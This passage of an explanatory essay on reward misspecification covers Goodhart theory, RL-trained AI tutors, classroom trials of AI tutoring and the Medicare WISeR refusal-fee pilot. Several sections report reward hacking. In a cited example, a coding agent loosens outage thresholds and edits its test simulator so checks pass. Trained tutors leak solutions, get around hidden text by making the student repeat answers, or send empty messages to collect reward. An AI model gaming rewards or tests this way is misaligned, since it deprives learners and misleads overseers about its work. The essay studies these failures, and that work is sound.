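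Leaving the kitchen out of the reward is safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose instead that it can clean a room some of the time, and that the reward counts only the attic. If it cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, it scores 0.5 and cleans half a room on average. If it cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time, it scores 0.4 but cleans 1.4 rooms on average, so the reward favours the worse behaviour.

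Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. When the agent can choose any mixture of actions, an unhackable proxy must either rank all behaviour exactly as the true reward does or give all behaviour the same score. For a finite list of behaviours, other unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second result by excluding lists whose behaviours, plotted by how often each action occurs, all lie on one line. A language model picks its words by probability, so the first, more discouraging result fits it more closely.

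But a reward counts as "hackable" if some change could do harm, even if training never finds that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this definition is clearly too restrictive, since it counts nearly every possible reward as hackable, including useful ones. That seems fair, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definitions conservative. Their theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not help a developer choose between two imperfect rewards.

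### How far training can safely go

To study what happens in practice as training continues, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton treated one reward function as the truth, trained a second model to imitate it, and then trained a language model to score highly on the imitation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) reports that true performance in their study rose and then fell, and that the effect was weaker when the imitation was larger or had learned from more data.

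Karwowski and colleagues tested how often stronger optimisation of a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They used small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses square by square, and made proxies of varying quality by blending the true reward with a random one. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of experiments. That percentage depends on the worlds and proxies they chose, so it is not an estimate for chatbots. The experiments do show that an imperfect proxy often does no such damage.

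Their explanation, like Baker's, uses the angle between the proxy and the true reward. All possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction. Training moves through the solid in the proxy's direction. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, where some limit binds, it has to turn and follow that face. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward, and this can happen again at each further face. In the teacher's case, the face is the ten-hour week. While she has spare time, she can add exam practice without taking time from the other skills.

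The researchers derive a rule for stopping optimisation before the true reward can fall. To apply it, a developer needs to know how wide the angle might be. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI don't know this. Nobody can write down exactly what people want, and a trained model doesn't perfectly pursue even the objective it was given, because its data, size and training time are limited. They conclude that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to lower the true reward, so optimisation of these systems needs a limit set on principle.

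This conclusion rests on a chain of arguments rather than a new theorem, and it is stronger for some uses than for others. A developer who cannot predict when further training will start to do damage may still notice when it does. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model with a weak grader, the model's score on a test not used in training peaked early, so tracking that score would have shown them when to stop. Such monitoring works if a held-out measure exists and the damage is reversible. Maier and colleagues worry mainly about systems that could resist correction, for which a warning after the peak may come too late.

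### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much information a reward must contain to be safe for an extremely capable agent. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so the tests still pass. The operator could forbid both tricks once it knew of them, but there are too many others to list.

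The proof compares two kinds of ignorance. An untrained robot with random settings falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superbly capable robot with a random goal rearranges the world to suit it, which is far worse. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold *V* between these two levels. Catastrophe in this sense means doing worse than harmless incompetence, which need not be a disaster in the everyday sense. To stay above the threshold, the reward needs at least

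bits about people's true preferences ≥ (1 / *p*) × *d*(*V*, *q*)

Here *q* is roughly how well things turn out when a capable agent pursues a random goal. The function *d* is the relative entropy, which measures how far apart two probabilities are, and *p* is the chance that a capable agent can bring about the most attainable outcome. The factor 1/*p* appears because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the reward must also identify roughly 1/*p* alternatives.

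Suppose *V* is 0.5, *q* is one in a million and *p* is one in a billion (all invented). Then *d* is about 9 bits and the reward needs at least 9 billion bits, or about 1.1 gigabytes. That is a great deal of human judgement, though it is easy to store. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome could take terabytes and that a safe reward might need millions or billions of them, which is infeasible. The size of the obstacle depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

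It also depends on several assumptions:

- The developer fixes the reward at the start.
- The reward scores outcomes, not the actions that led to them.
- The agent knows its environment and finds the behaviour with the highest expected reward.
- People's preferences are independent of what is attainable.
- Knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other.

The last assumption is the least realistic, since a teacher who approves of one clear explanation has given some information about similar ones. A second theorem relaxes it by sorting outcomes into groups, with perfect generalisation within each group and none between them. The bound can then be much smaller if some groups are easy to reach. The researchers argue that it stays large in the coding example, but this relies on the further assumption that similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable.

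Their companion result is more hopeful. It limits the agent by choosing behaviour that maximises

*λ* × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from starting behaviour)

where a small *λ* means weak optimisation. However few bits the developer can supply, there is some proxy of that size, and some *λ*, with which the agent does better than the best untrained behaviour. The proof requires a finite number of behaviours and outcomes, and starting behaviours that look equally good in advance but can differ in fact. It does not promise that every small proxy is useful, and it doesn't tell anyone how to find the right *λ*.

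### Weak bonuses, short training and other remedies

Developers of language models already use a formula of this kind. According to Wang and colleagues, standard training on human feedback maximises

(average reward) − *β* × (distance from the reference model)

where the reference model is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Dividing by *β* gives the formula of Marklund and colleagues, with *λ* = 1/*β*. The teacher in Baker's model does something similar when she maximises her bonus minus the cost of her effort. A large *β* therefore corresponds to a small bonus. In the opening example, a limit that stopped the shift at eight hours and two would preserve 8 of the 10 points of value.

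Early stopping limits the same movement by ending training sooner. Both methods hold back good changes as well as bad ones. A drift penalty measures how far the model has moved, but not whether it has improved. Both methods also need a decent starting point. The fixed salary in Holmström and Milgrom's model works only because people do a reasonable job without a bonus. If the reference model already gives pupils the answers, a strong penalty will help preserve that tendency.

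An employer can also choose whom to hire. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) shows that a company may do best to appoint a manager who cares more than its investors do about the badly measured aim. The company can then offer stronger rewards for the well-measured one. Paying more for the badly measured aim would not work, according to *Misaligned Agents* (2026), because it would encourage more gaming. A school might similarly appoint a teacher who loves debate and pay a bonus for marks. A developer could try the equivalent by first training an AI tutor on examples of patient discussion and then rewarding test results, although neither paper tests this on AI.

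Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend dividing jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest for a fixed salary. This advice applies well to AI. An AI tutor could handle vocabulary drill, which a quiz measures fairly completely, while the teacher leads discussions. The school would still have to set aside time for the discussions, because a tutor rewarded for quiz scores gains from every extra minute of drill.

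When an AI system only has to make a prediction, the developer can keep contested aims out of training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives conditions under which it is better to train for accurate probabilities and apply preferences afterwards. Suppose a benefit office thinks that refusing a valid claim is three times as bad as paying an invalid one. It should pay a claim whenever the model's estimate of the chance that it is valid is 25% or more. If ministers change their minds about the ratio, the office can change the threshold without retraining the model. This requires staff who can apply the threshold properly, and past records that show which claims were really valid, not just which ones officials approved.

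Another remedy is to keep changing the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, a person can benefit from a robot by updating its reward at regular intervals, even if the robot would do harm under any fixed reward. Marklund and colleagues also see promise in agents that keep learning what people want, for instance by asking when they are uncertain. They leave the question of when this prevents catastrophe to future work.

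### Where the comparison fails

Noise in a performance measure matters less for AI than for people. Teachers dislike uncertain income, so a noisy measure is a reason to pay them a smaller bonus. A model has no income, and random errors in its reward largely average out, though consistent errors do not. Baker's point about alignment therefore matters more for AI than the older worry about risk.

Effort also limits a teacher and an AI tutor differently. A teacher has limited hours and gets tired, so she will do only so much drilling for a small bonus. An AI tutor doesn't tire, but each extra exercise uses up some of the pupil's limited attention. In the economists' formulas, workers bear the burden of their own effort and take it into account. A pupil's wasted evening affects the AI tutor's reward only if the developer includes it.

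The economic models also assume a known list of actions. A head teacher can guess most of what staff might do to raise marks, but a training algorithm may reinforce behaviour that nobody thought of. This difference is the main reason to take the proof by Marklund and colleagues seriously despite its assumptions. People invent new tricks too, but colleagues, inspectors and their own consciences often restrain them.

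*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares misspecified rewards with contracts that cannot cover every case, and notes that people often sign these contracts expecting a court or other third party to settle later what they left out. If a school raised its average mark by forcing out weak pupils, a judge could rule against it even if no target had mentioned them. A training algorithm applies the reward as written, so someone has to notice the missing pupils and change the reward before the next training run.

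## What did AI tutors learn when they were rewarded for students' learning?

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) rewarded an AI tutor for what the student could do after the lesson. The tutor learned to give away the solution in nine lessons out of ten, even though this reward seems clearly better than one for correct exercises. Adding a penalty for giving away solutions prevented most of these cases.

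Both the tutor and the student were language models. The tutor was a small open model (Qwen2.5-7B). The student was another (Llama-3.1-8B), which the researchers did not train, so it stayed the same throughout. They chose 10,000 mathematics problems that the student could solve alone between 1% and 60% of the time. Training then repeated these steps:

1. The tutor and the student discuss a problem for up to 16 messages.
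2. The student attempts the same problem several times, with the whole conversation still available to it.
3. A third model judges whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether its help was good teaching.
4. The training algorithm compares eight conversations about the same problem and makes the tutor's messages in the higher-scoring ones more likely. Every message in a conversation gets equal credit.

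The reward for a conversation is

reward = *s* − *λ*(1 − *p*)

where *s* is the share of the student's attempts that are right, *p* is 1 if the judge accepts the conversation and 0 if it does not, and *λ* is the size of the penalty.

Suppose a student gets a problem right 95% of the time after the tutor states the answer, and 60% of the time after good hints. With no penalty, telling earns a reward of 0.95 and hinting earns 0.60. A penalty of 0.5 for telling reduces its reward to 0.45, so hinting earns more. But on a harder problem, where the student succeeds only 30% of the time after hints, telling earns more again. A penalty above 1 would favour hinting on every problem, provided that the judge caught every leaked answer and accepted every good conversation.

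The researchers tested the trained tutors on 500 new problems and used a different model to count the leaks:

| Tutor | Rise in share of problems solved (points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| *λ* = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| *λ* = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| *λ* = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| *λ* = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| *λ* = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| *λ* = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

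Training without a penalty tripled the leaks, even though the tutor had instructions not to give answers away. Some tutors trained with a low penalty also broke the answer into fragments, asking questions like "2+3=?" that left the student almost nothing to do. Leaks did not fall steadily as the penalty rose (a penalty of 1 left more leaks than 0.75), so small differences between rows probably mean little.

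Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe a trade-off between the student's success and good teaching. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1.5 lowered success by 15 points. Part of this trade-off comes from the test, because a student who has just read the answer can copy it, so some of the lost points never reflected learning.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) changed the test. Its title refers to an old dilemma in teaching: students get stuck if a tutor helps too little, but they learn nothing if the tutor helps so much that the work is done for them.

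In their version, the student takes a transfer test, which poses a new problem that needs the same method as the lesson. If the lesson was about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 (53), the test asks for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034 (50), so remembering the first answer does not help. A larger model wrote 8,671 such variants and then solved each one from scratch. The researchers kept only the variants where its two answers matched.

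The test also replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)", so the student model can read only its own messages from the lesson.

To measure progress, the researchers have the student attempt the variant 16 times before any lesson and 16 times afterwards. They then calculate the normalised learning gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

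If the student gets 4 of 16 attempts right before the lesson and 7 afterwards, it has gained 3 of the 12 it had missed, which scores 0.25. Going from 8 to 10 gains 2 of the 8 missed, which also scores 0.25. A tutor can therefore earn as much reward from a hard problem as from an easy one. When the student gets worse, the score is the change as a share of all 16 attempts, so a fall from 8 to 6 scores −2/16, or −0.125.

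Like a value-added model, this measure credits the tutor only with a student's change from a starting point. The tutor can't lower that starting point because the student takes the first test before the lesson.

Finally, everything the tutor says must be correct, and the tutor must not give away the solution. If a judge model finds that a conversation fails either condition, the reward is −0.2, however much the student gained. The second condition is strict enough that a tutor fails it by naming the key method before the student has tried anything, or by asking a question that contains the key step, such as "what do you get when you factor out x?" If the conversation passes both conditions, the reward is the student's gain, reduced if the tutor was long-winded.

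### Telling cost nothing, so it continued

One might expect the new test to be enough by itself, since a tutor can no longer profit from stating an answer that the student will never need. Macina and colleagues checked this by removing one part of the design at a time and training a small tutor again:

| Version | Gain on the new problem | Lessons that handed over the solution | Replies rated above a human teacher's |
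|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Trained on the same problem, not a variant | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Trained with the tutor's words visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

The 13% in the last row is unreliable because that tutor often ran out of space while reasoning and sent the student an empty message, which can't leak anything. The last column comes from a separate scoring model, which compared the tutor's replies with what human teachers had written at the same point in existing dialogues.

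Without the conditions, the tutor handed over the solution about twice as often, but the simulated student's gain was practically the same. The student improved by roughly 0.24 whether it worked out the steps or copied them. Handing over the solution therefore neither raised nor lowered the reward, so training did not remove this behavior. Even a tutor from the 2025 project, which handed over the solution in 83% of lessons, produced a gain of 0.13. The researchers infer that much of any tutor's gain comes from the student's own attempts.

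During development, some tutors also got around the hidden text by stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it. This put the answer into the student's own messages, which the test left visible. Other tutors sent messages with no content and collected the reward for progress the student made alone. The researchers found such tricks partly by reading conversations, and the judge's instructions for the correctness condition now rule out both.

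The experiment had one training run per version and one size of model, so repeating it could change the exact figures. The conditions also reduced how often tutors told students the solution, but did not stop it. The small tutor still did so in 31% of lessons, and the largest one did so in 9%, the same as before its training.

Leak rates from the two projects aren't comparable. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B model leaked in 29% of conversations in the 2025 tests and in 93% in the 2026 tests. The stricter definition probably explains much of that difference, though the tutors were also given different instructions. A school that read "leaks in 5% of lessons" in a product description would need to know what the developer counted as a leak.

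### What a one-problem lesson leaves out

The reward did not specify teaching methods, so the tutor's behavior after training shows which methods increased the reward. In the largest model, guiding questions rose from 23% to 41% of the tutor's moves, and requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9% to 22%. Explanations fell from 19% to 4%. Teachers would mostly welcome these changes. They did not come from the reward alone, because the tutor was also told in its training instructions that students remember best what they put into their own words.

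The tutor also stopped setting independent work, which made up 0.0% of its moves after training. Good teachers help a lot with the first problem, less with the next, and finally leave the student to work alone. Working alone carries an immediate risk that the student gets stuck, while most of the benefit comes on later problems. Each simulated lesson covered one problem and ended with the test, so the reward included the risk but not that later benefit.

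This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which predicts that an aim omitted from the reward will fall to its lowest possible level. But the reward also omitted encouragement, which stayed at about 2%. This is probably because praise hardly displaces anything the reward covers, whereas time students spend working alone replaces guided questions that raise the score.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI assistants in general are short-sighted in the same way. Unlike a human mentor, it says, current systems do not track a person's progress or put the person's growth ahead of immediate results.

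Developers can reward a tutor over a longer period. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a programming course for 1,047 students at ten high schools in Taipei. Every student had the same chatbot, but for some, an algorithm also chose the next problem. An algorithm that plans a sequence of problems can, in principle, account for how struggling today may help a student next week. But it gets feedback on its choices later and has to divide the credit among more events.

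### A student that never gets bored

Researchers use simulated students because training with them is fast. A typical training run for the 2026 tutor used 25,600 conversations and finished in 10 to 12 hours. A school could not supply that many lessons in a day, and most of the early lessons would be too poor to give to real students.

The usual way to simulate a student is to instruct a capable model to act like one. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a "competence paradox" that developers train a model to know as much as possible and then ask it to show partial knowledge and believable misconceptions. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared simulated students with records of real mathematics tutoring. Models that were only instructed to act as students did poorly, while those trained on real dialogues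 did much better but were still limited.

Both tutor-training projects avoided some of this by choosing a weaker model that makes real mistakes, but it still differs from a human student. Its underlying knowledge never changes, so "learning" means only that it has useful text from the lesson in front of it during the test. The simulation ends there, so it can't show whether a student would forget the lesson by the following week. The model is also more cooperative than most 14-year-olds. In the 2026 project, it is told that it will be tested and that it should work with the teacher, who knows more mathematics.

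An unrealistic simulated student can distort both a tutor's training and its evaluation. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, warns that simulated students can inflate success rates and make weak tutoring look effective. If developers train and test a tutor with the same simulated student, the test will have the same flaws as the training. Macina and colleagues partly guarded against this by also testing their tutor with a different student model and a different judge, and it did well. But the second student model may differ from a child in the same ways as the first, since both are language models.

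### What happened in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI tutors with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without help. Each exam question closely resembled a practice question, so the exam was a transfer test much like the one in the 2026 simulation.

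The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise in one of three ways. Some had only their books. Some had "GPT Base", which worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. The rest had "GPT Tutor", which received the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, along with instructions to give hints instead of answers. These marks out of 100 follow from the results in the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*:

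| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. A developer who rewarded practice marks would have preferred it to no AI. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks, but its users did no better on the exam than students who used books.

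The pupils' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and it gave the correct answer only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues think the poor exam marks came from pupils who relied on the tool instead of doing the work. The wrong answers were probably not the main reason, because faulty reasoning from the AI on a practice problem lowered pupils' marks on that problem but made no detectable difference to their marks on the matching exam question. Pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than others, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better in the exam.

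These results make telling students the answer look worse than the simulations did. The simulated student gained as much from copying as from working, while real pupils who could ask for answers fell behind. But the simulation compares the same student before and after the lesson, whereas the Turkish trial compares pupils who had AI with pupils who spent the same time practising alone. Pupils with GPT Base may have learned something, but less than they would have from a textbook. A normalised gain can't show that loss, because it doesn't account for what the student would otherwise have done with the time.

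### Same question or next topic?

In the spring of 2025, Google and Eedi, a British mathematics platform, tried out LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform provided a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which LearnLM drafted the messages and a human tutor checked every one. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, report how often the pupils then answered correctly:

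| Help | Same question again | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with human checks | 93.0% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's lead over written hints fell from 28 points on the same question to 10 on the next topic. A developer who tested pupils on the same question, as in the 2025 simulation, would have greatly overestimated how much they could carry over to new work. On the next topic, LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points, with an uncertainty range of −1.4 to 12.4, so it may have been no better than they were.

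A version closely related to LearnLM had scored poorly in the 2025 simulation. It almost never leaked a solution, but it raised the simulated student's success by only 4.3 points, and the researchers suggested it might be too reluctant to help. LearnLM did at least as well as experienced teachers when it tutored real pupils under human supervision. The two settings differ in too many ways to tell which gave the more accurate picture of the model, but a developer who had relied on the simulation might have discarded a useful tutor.

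The supervisors sent 76% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged or with only trivial changes. The most common reason for an edit (44% of edits) was pacing. LearnLM kept asking pupils to dig deeper after they had understood and wanted to move on, and some lost interest. Training with a simulated student that never loses interest gives a tutor no incentive to stop asking. The trial therefore measured what LearnLM and the supervisors achieved together, and the supervisors supplied part of what simulated training leaves out.

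### The trials of 2026

Newer trials have been more encouraging than the one in Turkey. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone, half of which used the Gemini chatbot in lessons that their own teachers planned and led. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI tutor called Medly with ordinary revision for GCSE science. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, and tested them a week later without AI. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, helped lecturers build AI aids for their own courses and randomly chose which classes started first.

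| Trial | Students | Effect on later tests (standard deviations) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Sierra Leone | 1,763 | 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.49 |
| Medly, GCSE science | 644 | 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.48 |
| Contractor and Reyes, after a week | 211 | 0.21 | could just be chance |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 | 0.32 | 0.06 to 0.59 |

An effect of 0.26 would move a pupil from the middle of her year group to about the 60th percentile. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 earlier experiments and found an average effect of 0.19, so the Turkish result is no longer typical.

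Each trial has weaknesses. Of the pupils who took the first science test, 31% missed the final one, and more of those missing were from the group without Medly. The Sierra Leone classes also got devices, work in pairs and newly planned lessons, so Gemini may not have caused all of the improvement. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. On the published estimates, a pupil one standard deviation below average would have gained about 0.06, and a pupil one standard deviation above average about 0.45.

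Claims that AI tutors equal human tutors also depend on how "equal" is defined. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found AI and human tutoring equivalent. It defined "equivalent" as a difference of less than 0.25 standard deviations, a threshold about as large as the whole effect in Sierra Leone.

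The trials with people confirm that how well students perform with help is a poor measure of how much they learn. Besides the Turkish and British results, Contractor and Reyes found that students who had AI write for them handed in essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when they wrote without AI, they had no advantage. The evidence is limited because only a handful of students, about 9% of the AI users, worked this way, and they chose to do so, but the drop was very large.

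Student satisfaction is no better as a reward. The Turkish pupils thought well of a tutor that taught them nothing extra. In the university trial, exam results rose but course ratings did not, even though students who said the AI aids had improved the course outnumbered those who said the aids had made it worse by 16 to 1.

There is less evidence that refusing to give answers makes a tutor effective. GPT Tutor gave hints and avoided the harm that GPT Base did, but it also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes, which GPT Base lacked, and it did not raise exam marks. In Sierra Leone, pupils learned more with Gemini, which gave direct solutions in only 2% of its messages, but no class there had a version that gave answers freely. Li and colleagues say their trial was too small to show which designs worked best.

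Neither tutor-training project tested its tutor on pupils. The most useful next trial would give some classes the 2026 tutor trained with the two conditions and other classes the version trained without them. Tests with the simulated student could not distinguish the two versions. The trial should last a term, so that any effects of never letting pupils work alone have time to appear, and end with an unaided exam.

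## How do governments score and pay for AI agents now?

In January 2026 the US government began paying six technology firms to use AI to review Medicare requests for medical treatment. The firms earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a request and nothing when they approve one. This payment rule affects patients, and it is harder to change than a training reward because it is written into contracts. A developer who finds that an AI tutor gives answers away can change its reward and retrain it within a day.

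The pilot is called WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose one firm each for Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031. The pilot covers about a dozen non-emergency services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that don't heal.

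Doctors in traditional Medicare used to rarely need permission before treating someone, but in the six states they can now either ask for approval first or treat the patient and let the firm review the claim before Medicare pays. Either way, the firm has to apply Medicare's existing coverage rules. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible, but a clinician must review every refusal.

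### What a refusal earns

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out how to calculate the firm's fee for refusing a request:

fee = *B* × (1 − *d*) × 0.25 × *m*

where

- *B* is the regional benchmark, the average amount Medicare paid in that state over the previous 12 months for a visit that included the service,
- *d* is the discount, the share of claims for the service that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in 2025,
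- 0.25 is the payment rate, the same for every service and state,
- *m* is the quality multiplier, which is 1 if the firm earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 0.95 if it earns 60% to 84%, and 0.90 if it earns less.

If the doctor has already treated the patient, the amount Medicare would have paid on that claim replaces *B*. The discount is a simple form of attribution. Medicare's ordinary contractors refused some claims before the pilot, so the firm gets no credit for that share of the savings.

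For an example, take a nerve stimulator. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research organisation, puts the average Medicare payment for stimulator services at $17,200 in 2024. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) uses a discount of 3% as an illustration. With these figures and a top quality score, the fee is

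$17,200 × 0.97 × 0.25 × 1 = $4,171.

| Firm's decision | Fee with the top quality score | Fee with the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal | $4,171 | $3,754 |
| Wrong refusal, later overturned | $0 | $0 |
| Wrong refusal, never overturned | $4,171 | $3,754 |
| Approval, right or wrong | $0 | $0 |

The firm earns as much from a wrong refusal that nobody overturns as from a correct one. It earns nothing from approving the stimulator for a patient who needs it, even though reaching that decision costs money.

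CMS has a reason to pay for savings. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they earn more by treating more, and some treatments do patients no good. CMS cites an official estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on such low-value services in 2022. Requiring approval can reduce this waste. An evaluation found no rise in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths after Medicare began requiring approval for routine ambulance trips. But CMS describes giving reviewers a share of the savings as a new way to pay them, so the ambulance scheme is weak evidence that approval rules remain safe when the reviewer profits from refusing.

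### Do the safeguards remove the incentive?

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards against wrongful refusals. A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes, and the firm has to pay for each new review. She can also ask to discuss the request with a clinician at the firm. If the refusal is overturned, the firm loses its fee, and CMS takes back any fee it has already paid if a later appeal succeeds.

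Whether this is enough depends on how many wrong refusals stand. Suppose that refusing a request costs the firm $100 more than approving it, because a clinician has to check the refusal, and that reversing a refusal later costs another $100 (both figures are invented). If *s* is the share of wrong refusals that stand, the firm's average gain from refusing a valid stimulator request instead of approving it is

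$4,171*s* − $100 − $100(1 − *s*).

This is positive whenever *s* is above about 5%, so doctors and patients would have to overturn about 95 of every 100 wrong refusals to make them unprofitable. For a treatment that costs Medicare $400, the fee is $97, so a wrong refusal would lose money even if nobody objected. The incentive is strongest for expensive services, and it grows if AI makes reviews cheaper.

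Appealing is harder than resubmitting. According to the guide, a doctor who wants to appeal must first warn the patient that Medicare may not pay, then provide the treatment, submit the claim and have Medicare refuse it. Few people would go ahead with a $17,200 implant on those terms. If the patient goes without the treatment, there is no claim to appeal, and the firm keeps its fee.

Another safeguard limits the firm to one payment per patient and service, however often the doctor resubmits the request. This stops the firm from collecting repeatedly by refusing the same request, a loophole similar to the one that let hospitals record several episodes of care for one patient. But the guide counts a request as new if it comes from a different doctor or at least 120 days after the first decision, so the firm can still collect a second fee for the same patient and service.

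CMS also audits the firms' decisions, and the results count towards their quality scores. Critics point out that a low score costs a firm little. A firm that correctly refuses 1,000 stimulators in a quarter earns about $4.17 million, and loses 10% of that if its score falls from the top band to the lowest. It can make up the loss with 112 wrong refusals that aren't overturned, because 1,112 × 0.9 is slightly more than 1,000. The multiplier is the same for all scores below 60%, so a firm that scores 20% gets the same rate as one that scores 59%.

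The quality score also covers timeliness, so even this small penalty doesn't depend on accuracy alone. CMS can also take stronger action outside the formula by demanding a plan of correction, withholding payment or removing a firm from the pilot. These powers give a firm that hopes to earn fees for six years a good reason to avoid mistakes, as long as the audits catch them.

The last safeguard is the clinician who reviews each refusal, and the formula counts that clinician only as a cost. The clinician may well catch the software's errors, but works for a firm that earns more when refusals stand. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, adds that AI recommendations often influence the people who are supposed to check them.

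Together, these rules make careless refusals of cheap treatments unprofitable. They do much less to deter refusals of expensive treatments when patients are unlikely to contest them. A firm could come to refuse more of these treatments without planning to, or even training its AI on fees. If it tried two versions of its software and kept the one that earned more, it would tend to keep the one that refused patients whose doctors seldom object, for instance because they work in small practices without billing staff. There is no evidence that any firm has done this, but outsiders know little about how the systems work.

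### Savings that the formula gets wrong

The fee depends on spending that Medicare "averted", but the formula can count spending that Medicare only postponed. If the firm refuses a patient's request in January and approves a new one in June, the January refusal still meets the guide's conditions for payment, so Medicare pays the firm for the refusal and also pays for the treatment.

The formula also doesn't subtract the cost of any care the patient receives instead from the savings. Someone who can't get an injection for back pain may need stronger painkillers or an operation. CMS said in 2025 that it would watch for more surgery, more painkiller prescriptions, unplanned hospital stays and deaths. These outcomes don't currently affect the firms' pay, so they could serve as held-out measures. CMS has said it may add more measures to the pay formula.

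Like the activity counts for fire services, the fee gives no credit for prevention. CMS requires the firms to teach doctors the coverage rules and to suggest better alternatives when refusing a request. A firm that did this so well that doctors stopped sending unjustified requests would save Medicare a lot of money but earn nothing.

The exemption for reliable doctors creates a similar problem. A doctor who submits at least ten requests in an assessment period, and has at least 90% of them approved, can skip the reviews for a year or more. The firm saves the cost of reviewing her requests but can no longer earn fees from them. If she submits ten requests for expensive devices, she still qualifies after one refusal but not after two. CMS sensibly forbids firms to set the threshold above 90%, but the firms still make the decisions that determine whether a doctor reaches it. According to National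 Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026), the exemptions were due to start in Washington state on 6 July 2026, with the other states to follow.

### The first year

Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study comparing health records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country. In the first six months of the pilot, patients in the six states had 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected from the trend elsewhere. Use of the other services in the study was nearly 20% lower. Because the study doesn't depend on the firms' own reports, it is better evidence than their fees would be.

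The researchers can't tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. The drop was largest in the first three months and then shrank, so part of it may have been a backlog. The drop also includes treatments that doctors never requested, perhaps because the paperwork wasn't worth the trouble. Paperwork could discourage doctors from giving useful injections just as easily as useless ones.

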